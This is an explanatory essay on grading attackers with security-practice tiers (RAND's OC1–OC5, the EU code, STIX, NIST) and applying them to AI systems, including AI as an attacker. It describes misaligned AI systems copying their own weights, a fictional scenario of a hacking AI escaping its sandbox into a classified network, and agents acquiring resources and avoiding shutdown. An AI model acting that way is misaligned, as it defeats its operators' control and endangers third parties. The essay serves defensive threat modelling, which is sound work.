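# Attacker tiers from security practice, applied to AI systems' resources

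## What it means to grade an attacker, and to treat an AI system as one

Security practitioners grade attackers by what they can bring to an attack: people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and prior access to the target. The grades run from the lone amateur to the intelligence service of a large state. The best-known scale in AI security has five tiers, which the research organisation RAND developed to decide how well AI companies must guard their models against theft. Such scales were designed with human attackers in mind. AI systems can now carry out long stretches of an attack with little human help, and some researchers have begun to plan for a system that is itself the attacker, acting against the people who run it or against outsiders they never meant it to affect.

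A system in that position has no sponsor to fund it, but it has the accounts, tools, network connections and computing power that its operators gave it. A defender could grade those resources to learn what kind of adversary to prepare for.

### Why defenders grade attackers

A threat model sets out what a defender has to protect, who might attack it and by what routes. Every defender has one, even if it is never stated. A householder who fits an ordinary door lock expects it to stop an opportunist trying door handles, but not a professional with an hour to spare. Stronger locks cost more and none stops everybody, so choosing a lock also means choosing which burglars it should stop. Security engineers make that choice explicit, because calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against.

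The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers that sign it to state in writing which threat actors their security should stop. (A threat actor is whoever or whatever carries out a hostile operation, and an operation is one sustained attempt against one target or goal.) The list must include "non-state external threats", which the code defines almost entirely by quantities, as operations on the scale of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, and with major attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. Apart from excluding states, this definition grades attackers by what they have to work with, not by their identity or motive. A developer that meets only this goal has accepted, on the record, that a foreign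 intelligence service might get in.

Grades also let people share a warning without revealing a secret. The US Department of Energy's *Categorizing Threat* focuses on utilities and other owners of critical infrastructure. An intelligence analyst may know which group is probing a power grid but be unable to name it to the company that runs the grid. The analyst can instead use a set of generic threat profiles to give the company the group's threat level, and the company can decide how much to spend on defending against threats at that level.

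Writers on AI safety often use "threat model" more loosely, for any chain of events through which an AI system might cause harm. The EU code uses "risk modelling" for that and reserves "threat modelling" for cybersecurity, where the phrase has a specific meaning. The cybersecurity meaning is the useful one for grading because it includes an attacker.

### Resources, capability and intent

Two burglars want to get into the same house. One can open almost any lock but has brought no tools, and the other is clumsy but has a key, so the clumsy one gets in. At the next house, where the clumsy burglar has no key, a set of picks would give the skilled one the advantage. The neighbour who waters the plants at the first house also has a key, but doesn't intend to steal anything.

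Resources are what an attacker has, such as a key, lock picks, a van or a free evening. Capability is the skill to use them, and intent is the wish to use them against a particular house. None of the three can be inferred from the others, and analysts record them separately, as in STIX, a data format for exchanging intelligence about attackers. The STIX specification from the standards body OASIS Open (2025) includes an example record for a fictional crime syndicate called Evil Org, with separate fields for sophistication ("advanced"), resource level ("team") and primary motivation ("organizational-gain"). OASIS Open's *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile* describes a second fictional group, Disco Team, whose sophistication is "expert", whose resource level is "organization" and whose one goal is to steal credit card credentials. An analyst who learned that Disco Team had lost its funding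 would change only the resource level.

The US standards agency NIST makes a similar division. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) lists four types of threat source. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations and states, and an assessor describes them by capability, intent and targeting. Accidental sources are users who make mistakes, and environmental sources include natural disasters. Structural sources include failing equipment and failing software, and this category is a reasonable fit for most software that goes wrong.

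The grade in the EU code is based mainly on resources and partly on skill (the ten professionals are experienced), and it assumes intent. That is reasonable for anyone choosing a lock, because a householder can estimate what a determined attacker might carry but cannot find out what every passer-by intends.

### Tool or threat actor

An AI system can enter a threat model in two ways, most often as a tool. STIX records tools separately from threat actors and links the two by the relation "uses". A tool's record has fields for its name, type, version and the stages of an attack it serves, but none for resources or motivation, which belong to the threat actor. When a criminal group uses an AI model to write deceptive emails, the defender grades the group. The model matters for its uplift, meaning how much it increases what the group can do.

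An AI system can also take the place of the threat actor. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and four co-authors from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers AI systems that could run multi-stage cyber campaigns for weeks or months without human supervision. The report classes such a system as a novel weapon as long as a state or a gang directs it, and as a threat actor if its operators permanently lose the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down.

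An AI system that carries out an attack in service of someone else's goals is a tool, however much of the work it does. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical operations against about 30 targets. Those agents were still tools, because the campaign served its sponsor's goals.

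Ee and colleagues describe three ways in which operators might lose control, and they fit the idea of an AI attacker unequally well:

- An adversary seizes the system's command channel and turns it on its owner. The attacker here is still human and has captured a good tool, so the grade belongs to the captor.
- Several agents, each working as designed, interact and bring down a network by accident. Nothing is steering towards the outage, and the event looks more like a structural failure than an attack.
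- The system is misaligned, which means that its behaviour departs from its operators' goals. In the report's example, a system built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.

Misalignment is the clearest case of an AI system as an attacker in its own right. The report also includes a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which one piece of software passes from one role to the other. A US intelligence agency tests an autonomous hacking system in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and gives it access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that it can practise setting up backup copies. The system passes the test, then finds a flaw in the software that walls off the sandbox and escapes into the classified network. Months later, security researchers in several countries report an unknown group attacking cloud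 providers. The report presents such an outcome as more speculative than misuse by states and criminals, and as unlikely with early systems.

The EU code already recognizes AI systems as possible attackers. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to sensitive resources, and one of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of storage. The word "insider" fits because an AI system working in a company starts with whatever access the company has given it, rather than having to break in.

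Treating an AI system as an attacker doesn't require a view on whether it is conscious or bears anyone ill will. The conventional definition of a threat actor does seem to require malice. The STIX wording, reproduced in a collection of data schemas called lmodel, describes threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations" whom an analyst believes to be acting with malicious intent. But a defender can drop the malice and lose nothing of practical use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a less demanding condition, misalignment, in which a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. The playbook distinguishes this from "pure malfunction", in which a system simply stops working as it should, as when early GPT models explained the word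 "distribute" to a user who had asked about a certain rare string of characters.

A misaligned AI agent may adapt to a defender's response in a way that a failed disk does not, even though misalignment could also be classed as a software defect under NIST's structural heading. When an engineer closes one route, an agent pursuing a goal its operators do not share may try other accounts or ports until something works, whether or not it is conscious. If it adapts like this, the defender has to plan for it as for an intruder, which includes asking what resources it has.

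### Affordances and the starting position

Researchers have mostly settled on "affordances" as a more exact word for a software system's resources. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, also from Apollo Research, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment makes available to it. Examples include internet access, an email account, a payment card, the right to run code and computing power.

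Stix and colleagues count permissions separately from access. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but not be authorised to publish any. When listing an attacker's resources, it is simpler to put access and permissions under one heading. A permission enforced by a technical control is a real limit, but one that exists only as an instruction does little to limit a misaligned system.

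The vocabulary varies between papers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" for a system's components and design, and "capabilities" for the actions it can take on its own with its tools, such as executing code. Most of the safety literature uses "capability" for something closer to skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This definition sets aside whether the system intends to do X. It doesn't specify what resources the system has when it tries, which matter, as the example of the skilled burglar without picks shows.

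Sharkey and colleagues close the gap by splitting capability according to affordances:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any affordances whatever. A chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage is absolutely capable of conversation, though it can do nothing at present.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
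- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could itself obtain from where it stands. The authors' example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but, with a web browser, could go and find a calculator.

Widening a system's affordances leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarges its contextual and reachable ones. The counterpart to intent is a system's propensities, its tendencies to behave in one way rather than another. A chatbot that usually refuses to write abusive text, but writes it when a user tricks it, has the capability but lacks the propensity. The EU code also lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk.

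| | The burglar | A STIX record | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | key, picks, free evening | resource level | affordances |
| Capability | skill with locks | sophistication | capabilities |
| Intent | wish to rob this house | goals, primary motivation | propensities |

Recent threat models with an AI attacker have much the same three parts. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers paths to disaster in which an AI system carries out the harmful steps without human involvement. It applies to systems that work inside an AI company's research operation, are highly capable, and are misaligned with a propensity to scheme, that is, to pursue their own goals covertly. The first condition gives the system resources, because it needs computing power and access to code to run experiments for the developer.

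An AI system's starting position is what it holds when a deployment begins. (A deployment is the period during which someone operates the system for one purpose under one set-up.) The starting position is the easiest part of the attacker's side of the threat model to find out, because the operators chose the accounts, the budget and the network rules, and can in principle list them all. Few defenders have ever had such a list for a human adversary. Propensities are hard to measure, especially in a system that conceals them, and capability tests can miss what a model can do.

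The list may not stay accurate. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges, so one entry on the list can be used to add others. Under the EU code, developers must update their risk reports when a model's affordances change materially. The code's examples are further training, additional tools and more computing power, all changes that a developer would ordinarily make. The notion of reachable capabilities also covers changes the system makes itself, and in 2026 AI systems under test acquired resources that nobody had assigned to them.

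Using attacker grades in this way raises two questions. The first is whether a defender can grade an AI system's starting position on the same scale as a human attacker's resources, with each grade meaning the same thing. The second is whether the grade still holds once the system is running.

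## RAND's five tiers of attacker and the assumptions behind them

RAND (2024) introduced its scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies can keep thieves from copying their most capable models. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Several AI companies had already promised to match their security to the dangers of each new model. RAND wanted policymakers and others outside the companies to be able to judge what those promises meant in practice, which required an agreed way to describe the attackers.

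### The five tiers

RAND calls the tiers "operational capacity categories", or OC1 to OC5. Each definition specifies who carries out a hypothetical operation, how much time and money they have, what infrastructure they already own and any prior access they had to the target.

| Tier and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access and state help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
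| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with some limited professional expertise in information security | several days | up to $1,000 | none | no prior access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 person, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal cyber infrastructure | no prior access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced information security professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major cyberattack infrastructure | no prior access, except for insiders |
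| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast | prior access not specified; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion | state-level, developed over decades | access developed over decades; the same state resources |

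Each tier's description sets a rough upper limit on capability. RAND places in a tier operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described, so an operation doesn't need to match the stated headcount. Four people with unusually good tools could mount an OC3 operation if they were about as capable as ten ordinary professionals.

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. The budget per person is $1,000 at OC1, $10,000 at OC2, $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. A standard operation by an intelligence service (OC4) therefore has no more money per person than a criminal syndicate (OC3), and that money has to last longer. But the intelligence service has more people, a wider mix of professions and the backing of a state, which can tap a telephone network or shield its hackers from prosecution.

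Infrastructure has its own column because the budget covers only "the specific operation". In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a flaw allowing an attacker to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that keeps a stock of such flaws and uses each one several times pays far less than that for one more attack. The $10 million budget of an OC4 operation is in addition to everything the state has already built.

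The titles in the first column are only examples of who might fall into a tier, and the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. OC1 is titled "amateur attempts", but RAND also puts experienced hackers there when they use the same attack on everyone indiscriminately. A criminal gang with only one competent member, who has a few weeks for the attack, would be running an OC2 operation, whatever the gang's reputation.

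RAND grades operations, so one organisation can appear in several tiers. A capable hacking group works at OC2 when it attacks a low-priority target and may reach OC3 when it commits its whole team. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. For comparison, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations of all kinds in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. A company therefore can't assign Russia to a single tier and has to ask how much Russia would spend on stealing its model in particular.

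RAND also defined the tiers as cumulative, so an operation in any tier can do everything that operations in lower tiers can do. Real attackers vary independently in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access, and RAND acknowledges that it reduced these to one dimension to allow rough comparison. It describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to pick the one that "best fits" the operation they fear, then adjust their defences where the fit is poor.

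### From attacks to security levels

A tier is useful to a defender only if it leads to a list of things to do. To draw up that list, RAND asked which attacks the operations in each tier could carry out. It interviewed 32 experts: 18 current or former senior staff at frontier AI organisations, 6 people who worked on information security in national security agencies, 6 prominent figures in the security industry and 2 specialists in insider threats.

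With help from experts and the published literature, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, reading secrets from a computer's electromagnetic emissions and seizing the building by force. RAND found evidence that most of them had been used in real attacks. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, and a few more because several experts vouched for them based on cases that had never become public.

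RAND then scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each tier. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND assumed that the target is an average technology company with only commonplace security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. When a tier contains different kinds of attacker, the score is for the kind that is best at that attack.

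RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most operations in the tier with the same number. It assigns each measure against a given vector to the lowest level whose tier scores above 1 on that vector.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which defence begins under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
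| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not know about) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Of the 38 vectors, 10 score above 1 even for an amateur (OC1). Another 5 first score above 1 at OC2, 14 at OC3, 8 at OC4 and only one, the military takeover, at OC5. The large group added at OC3 includes extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access to sensitive machines. Although OC5 adds only one vector, the odds of success rise between OC4 and OC5. The chance of getting an agent hired, for example, goes from roughly even to more than 80%.

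An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If an amateur has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent amateurs succeeds is 88%. RAND warns that the scores apply to single operations and that many attempts raise the total risk, which matters to a company famous enough to attract attackers every day.

The numbers are also less precise than a five-point table suggests. RAND's team collected first estimates, showed the experts tentative scores and then held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the results are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. RAND overruled experts when the record contradicted them, for instance when someone judged an attack infeasible for a kind of attacker that had already carried it out.

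The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also differed little over ordinary digital attacks but a great deal over physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence (obtaining secrets through people). Secrecy probably explains part of this. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of top-level state attacks, so outsiders have little evidence for checking the OC4 and OC5 scores. RAND concluded that its assessments could well understate the threat. It is much less certain what an operation with upper-tier resources can do than what a criminal gang can do, even though the upper tiers' definitions look precise.

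From the scores, and from further rounds of consultation, RAND drew up a benchmark for each level. The levels are cumulative, like the tiers.

| Level | What it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | multifactor authentication, basic security training |
| SL2 | most professional opportunistic efforts | weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
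| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the top institutions | weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the corresponding operations, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, because several of the necessary measures did not exist and a company would probably need help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while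 others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

A thief can also steal the ideas that went into a model. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), extended the framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A company can keep a frontier model's weights, which fill a very large file, on a few secured servers, but an insight may fit into a few sentences and may leak through code, a slide, a conversation at a party or a former employee's memory.

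The team kept the five attacker definitions from 2024 word for word. The number of attack vectors rose to 44. The team counts 38 of these as inherited, though some were heavily adapted. The six new ones include former employees, outside surveillance, coaxing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts took part in the main workshop; ten attended in person in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten sent in their judgements separately. The team also held eight longer interviews.

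The rating method changed slightly between 2024 and 2026. In 2026, participants gave yes-or-no judgements on whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could counter it, and the team converted the pooled answers into a five-point scale. A middling score in 2026 may therefore mean that the panel was divided, whereas in 2024 it meant roughly even odds of success. The team then compared the strength of the attackers with that of the proposed defences, and adjusted the levels where one was stronger than the other.

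Several vectors were feasible for attackers in every tier, including OC1. Exposed passwords, badly configured systems and indiscreet former employees help amateurs as much as spies, because they depend on the defender's mistakes. The participants worried most about human intelligence. They largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic emissions. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence thought them essential.

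In their 2026 work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker tiers to insights instead of weights, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reuse the tiers. Each tier describes an attacker, while the protective measures depend on what might be stolen. They leave each company to decide which insights deserve protection and against whom. A company could build level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its insights if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

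The team did not try to change the kind of attacker, and the attackers in all five tiers are still teams of people. Its scheme for sorting the workshop notes had one label for cases where a misaligned AI system leads to the theft of data or insights and another for attacks involving autonomous agents, but the final catalogue has no separate vector for either. AI systems appear in the catalogue mainly as coding assistants that leak information and as models that an adversary has poisoned during training.

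### Who uses the scale

Few AI companies refer to the tiers when they describe who might misuse their models. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of a threat actor that twelve developers gave when discussing cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in their safety policies. As of 21 April 2026, only Google DeepMind had cited RAND's scale in these descriptions. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025), the company argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". This wording differs slightly from RAND's scale, which grades operations rather than groups.

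The other policies describe actors in their own words or not at all. Magic, a company that builds coding models, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which is close to how RAND describes attackers. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" actors and OpenAI to "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actors in either field. Zhang looked for descriptions of people who might misuse a model, so the survey would miss a policy that cites RAND only in its chapter on preventing theft.

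The EU code draws on RAND's scale without naming it. Its definition of "non-state external threats", which specifies ten professionals and €1 million, matches the external half of OC3 almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. Any developer that signs the code therefore accepts the middle tier of RAND's scale as a minimum, whether or not its own policy mentions RAND.

### Other ways to describe an attacker

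Older schemes in security practice either record an attacker's attributes separately or rank attackers by different steps from RAND's. The STIX format records them separately. Version 2.1, as Zhang summarises it, offers twelve types of threat actor, seven roles, from sponsor to malware author, and a seven-level scale of sophistication from "none" to "strategic". It doesn't combine these fields into an overall ranking, so if one group has more skill and another more money, the record does not show which is the greater threat. RAND cited STIX for describing some of the same attributes, but RAND wanted a ranking.

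Under NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, an organisation first judges how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack, using three separate attributes: capability, intent and choice of targets. NIST expects adversaries not to attempt attacks that they know are beyond them. The organisation then judges how likely an attempt is to do harm, given its own weaknesses and safeguards. It can combine the two likelihoods by any rule, such as taking the higher figure, the lower one or a weighted average, provided it states the rule.

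Each RAND score combines three factors that NIST separates: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and the risk. The low scores for an armed break-in, for example, may reflect attackers' reluctance to risk a gunfight as well as a shortage of weapons. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

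The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had its own six-tier scale in 2013. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013) reports that attackers in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and many years creating vulnerabilities in systems that look well protected, and that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do so at the time. Most attackers can only exploit flaws that already exist.

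The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* recommends different kinds of response as the tiers rise. Well-executed defence can handle Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military has to prepare to limit the damage as well as fix known flaws. No one can fully defend against Tiers V and VI, so the board recommended deterrence. It thought this would work because the few states at that level have a lot to lose and the United States could probably identify the attacker. RAND instead recommends more and stricter security for each stronger tier, which suits a private company because it can't retaliate against a foreign state.

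### Four assumptions

RAND does not state the conditions under which its scale works, but readers can infer them from its definitions and method. Four of them matter when applying the tiers to a new kind of attacker.

1. **A defender can list the attacker's resources beforehand.** Each tier is a short inventory: so many people, so much money, this infrastructure, that access. The defender need not know what a particular gang has in the bank, since RAND asks only for a supposition about the sort of operation to prepare for. But the inventory has to be possible to write before the attack begins, and it has to include whatever makes the operation dangerous.

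2. **Resources rise together.** Going down the table of tiers, the number of people never falls, and skill, time, money and infrastructure all increase. This is what allows RAND to put attackers in a single order and to treat every tier as containing the ones below it. An operation with the budget of OC5 and the expertise of OC1 would have no obvious place.

3. **Resources stay roughly fixed during the operation.** The budget is a total, and the infrastructure exists before the attack starts. RAND does expect intruders to gain access inside the target as they go, and it lists the expansion of illegitimate access among its 38 vectors. It has no vector for an operation that begins with one person and $1,000 and acquires the means of a syndicate on the way. Each operation has one tier from start to finish.

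4. **The tier indicates what defence is needed.** RAND pairs OC1 with SL1, OC2 with SL2 and so on, by way of the feasibility scores. The pairing works if operations with similar resources can carry out similar attacks, so that a defender who knows the tier knows which attacks to expect. It also relies on the 2024 scores, which experts gave with human attackers in mind.

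## Grading the user, the system's performance or its starting position

RAND wrote its tiers for operations that people carry out. When applied to software, the phrase "an OC3 AI" could mean that the system's users are mounting OC3 operations, that the system can do the work of an OC3 operation by itself, or that it starts out with the resources of one.

Suppose a small web-design company buys an AI agent to check its own websites for security flaws. The junior employee who runs it has taken one short security course. If that employee turned the agent on a stranger's network, the operation would be OC1, because it would have one person, a few spare days and less than $1,000 behind it. But in laboratory tests, the same agent completes attacks that would take ten experienced professionals several months, so its performance is OC3. The company has given it $6,000 of prepaid cloud credit, a rented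 server and some ordinary scanning tools, but no login to anyone else's network. These resources are closest to OC2.

The agent therefore has a user grade of OC1, a performance grade of OC3 and a starting grade of OC2, and all three are correct.

### The user

Most published schemes grade the user because most deal with misuse. A developer about to release a model wants to know which attackers it would help and by how much.

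*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to answer that question for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and railway operators already write them. The template covers the simplest argument a developer can make, that a model is too weak to add much risk even without safeguards.

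The developer picks an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, tries to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators then assemble one set of exercises for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. They also estimate how well the non-expert and the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience, would score with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier, so if the non-expert cannot match the apprentice's score even with the model's help, the developer can claim that the model gives no uplift.

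Their ladder has seven tiers, and they equate three of them with RAND's.

| Tier in the template | Skill | Budget for one operation | RAND equivalent given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | no technical training | up to $1,000 | OC1 |
| Technical non-expert | some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | up to $1,000 | none |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | up to $1,000 | none |
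| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3 to 10 years in security | up to $1,000 | none |
| Cybersecurity expert | no definition | no definition | none |
| Moderately resourced nation state | experts in every part of the field | up to $1–10 million | OC4 |
| Well-resourced nation state | significant expertise in every part of the field | up to $10 million–$1 billion | OC5 |

The template's top two tiers follow RAND's budgets. Lower down, four of the seven tiers differ in skill but hardly in budget, which stays at $1,000. RAND's OC2 and OC3 have no stated counterpart. The lowest tiers match only loosely, since RAND's OC1 attacker has some professional expertise and several days, while the template's novice has no technical training and several weeks.

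The definition of uplift works well at the lower tiers. A model can teach a data analyst what an apprentice knows, and the two have the same budget. The definition is harder to interpret at higher tiers, because no chatbot gives a practitioner $10 million or a state's private collection of software flaws. "Uplift to OC4" can therefore only mean doing certain tasks as well as an OC4 team would. The employee at the web-design company who tells the agent to attack gets OC3 results but still has less than $1,000.

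A ladder of this kind also doesn't measure the number of attacks. If a model lets an apprentice attack a hundred companies in the time one used to take, the apprentice's tier doesn't change. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks. They suggest extending it to AI systems that act on their own, a possibility they still considered speculative in 2024.

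In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) focus on the volume of attacks. To compare the danger thresholds that different AI companies use, they converted them into expected harm per year, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage from each success. They sort attackers into five tiers, AT1 to AT5, and describe each tier mainly by the attacks it carries out. For stolen passwords, the largest AT1 category by number of attempts, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a $10,000 loss from each success, for a total of $80 billion a year.

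| Tier | Typical attacks | Attempts a year without AI | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by a model at the level of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | password theft, off-the-shelf malware | 100 million | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 2.5 million | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | ransomware and data theft against large firms | 75,000 | $150 billion | $18 billion |
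| AT4 | unknown flaws used against hardened targets, supply-chain attacks | 3,200 | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AT5 | disruption of infrastructure, national-scale compromise | 72 | $30 billion | about $0.01 billion |

(Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and the last column assumes that anyone could use it through a public interface.)

Anterola and colleagues chose these figures to illustrate a method, and adjusted them to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion, though the true total could be $100 billion or $1 trillion. They also describe the dominance of the bottom two tiers as a modelling choice. The table still shows why a user grade needs a head count. Attackers whom RAND would place near the bottom of its scale can matter a great deal if there are millions of them.

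Because the two scales use similar numbering, readers may treat AT3 as equivalent to OC3, which Anterola and colleagues warn against. They borrowed the structure of RAND's scale but changed the resources and skills in each tier, because RAND described attackers who want to steal from AI companies, while they describe attackers who use AI against everybody else. The scales are easy to confuse even within their paper, where a scenario from other researchers keeps its original label, "OC3 SME Ransomware", alongside the AT tiers.

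Zhang surveyed developers' safety policies and found little agreement on how to describe attackers. As a replacement, Zhang grades an attacker separately on six attributes, with no overall tier, and works through two fictional profiles. The scheme is meant chiefly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can never recall.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
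|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the field | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 (alone) | 2 of 5 (five people) |
| Infrastructure | 2 of 4 (shared university laboratory) | 3 of 4 (commercial attack tools, rented servers) |
| Money | under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | 1 to 6 months | 1 day to 1 week |

The researcher and the criminals need different kinds of help, though a hasty grader might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already understands microbiology and would gain most from help with planning, while the criminals need to learn about their target. Zhang therefore recommends testing the model on long planning tasks with real experts for the researcher, and on knowledge over several sessions for the criminals.

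Neither profile fits RAND's scale well, because RAND assumes that resources rise together. The researcher has OC1's money and OC3's time, while the gang has OC3's money but has to finish within a week. Zhang's scheme can describe both because it allows 12,500 combinations of grades, where RAND has five tiers. However, deciding which of two profiles is more dangerous then requires further argument.

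### The system's performance

A performance grade rates what a system can do without considering who uses it. The best-known example is the definition of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents in the March 2026 think-tank report that treats such agents first as weapons and then as possible threat actors. To qualify, a system must be able to run at least OC3-equivalent operations (ten experienced people, up to $1 million) without human supervision. It must be able to break into well-defended networks in many stages and to keep itself running, which includes setting up servers, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

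The word "equivalent" in that definition means that the system has to achieve what such an operation would achieve, but it doesn't need to have $1 million or command ten people.

The think tank chose OC3 for two reasons. First, attackers at that level move from easy targets to months-long campaigns that do serious damage, like the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. Second, operations at that level become useful to governments for spying on important targets, attacking infrastructure or securing access to systems for a future conflict, which gives states a reason to build such agents as well as defend against them.

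The $1 million threshold is less sharp than it seems. RAND gives the ransomware gang Conti as an example of OC3, while Zhang places Conti's campaigns between $1 million and $10 million, which is RAND's budget range for OC4. Some of this conflict disappears because RAND assigns tiers to operations rather than gangs, and Conti presumably spent more on some victims than on others.

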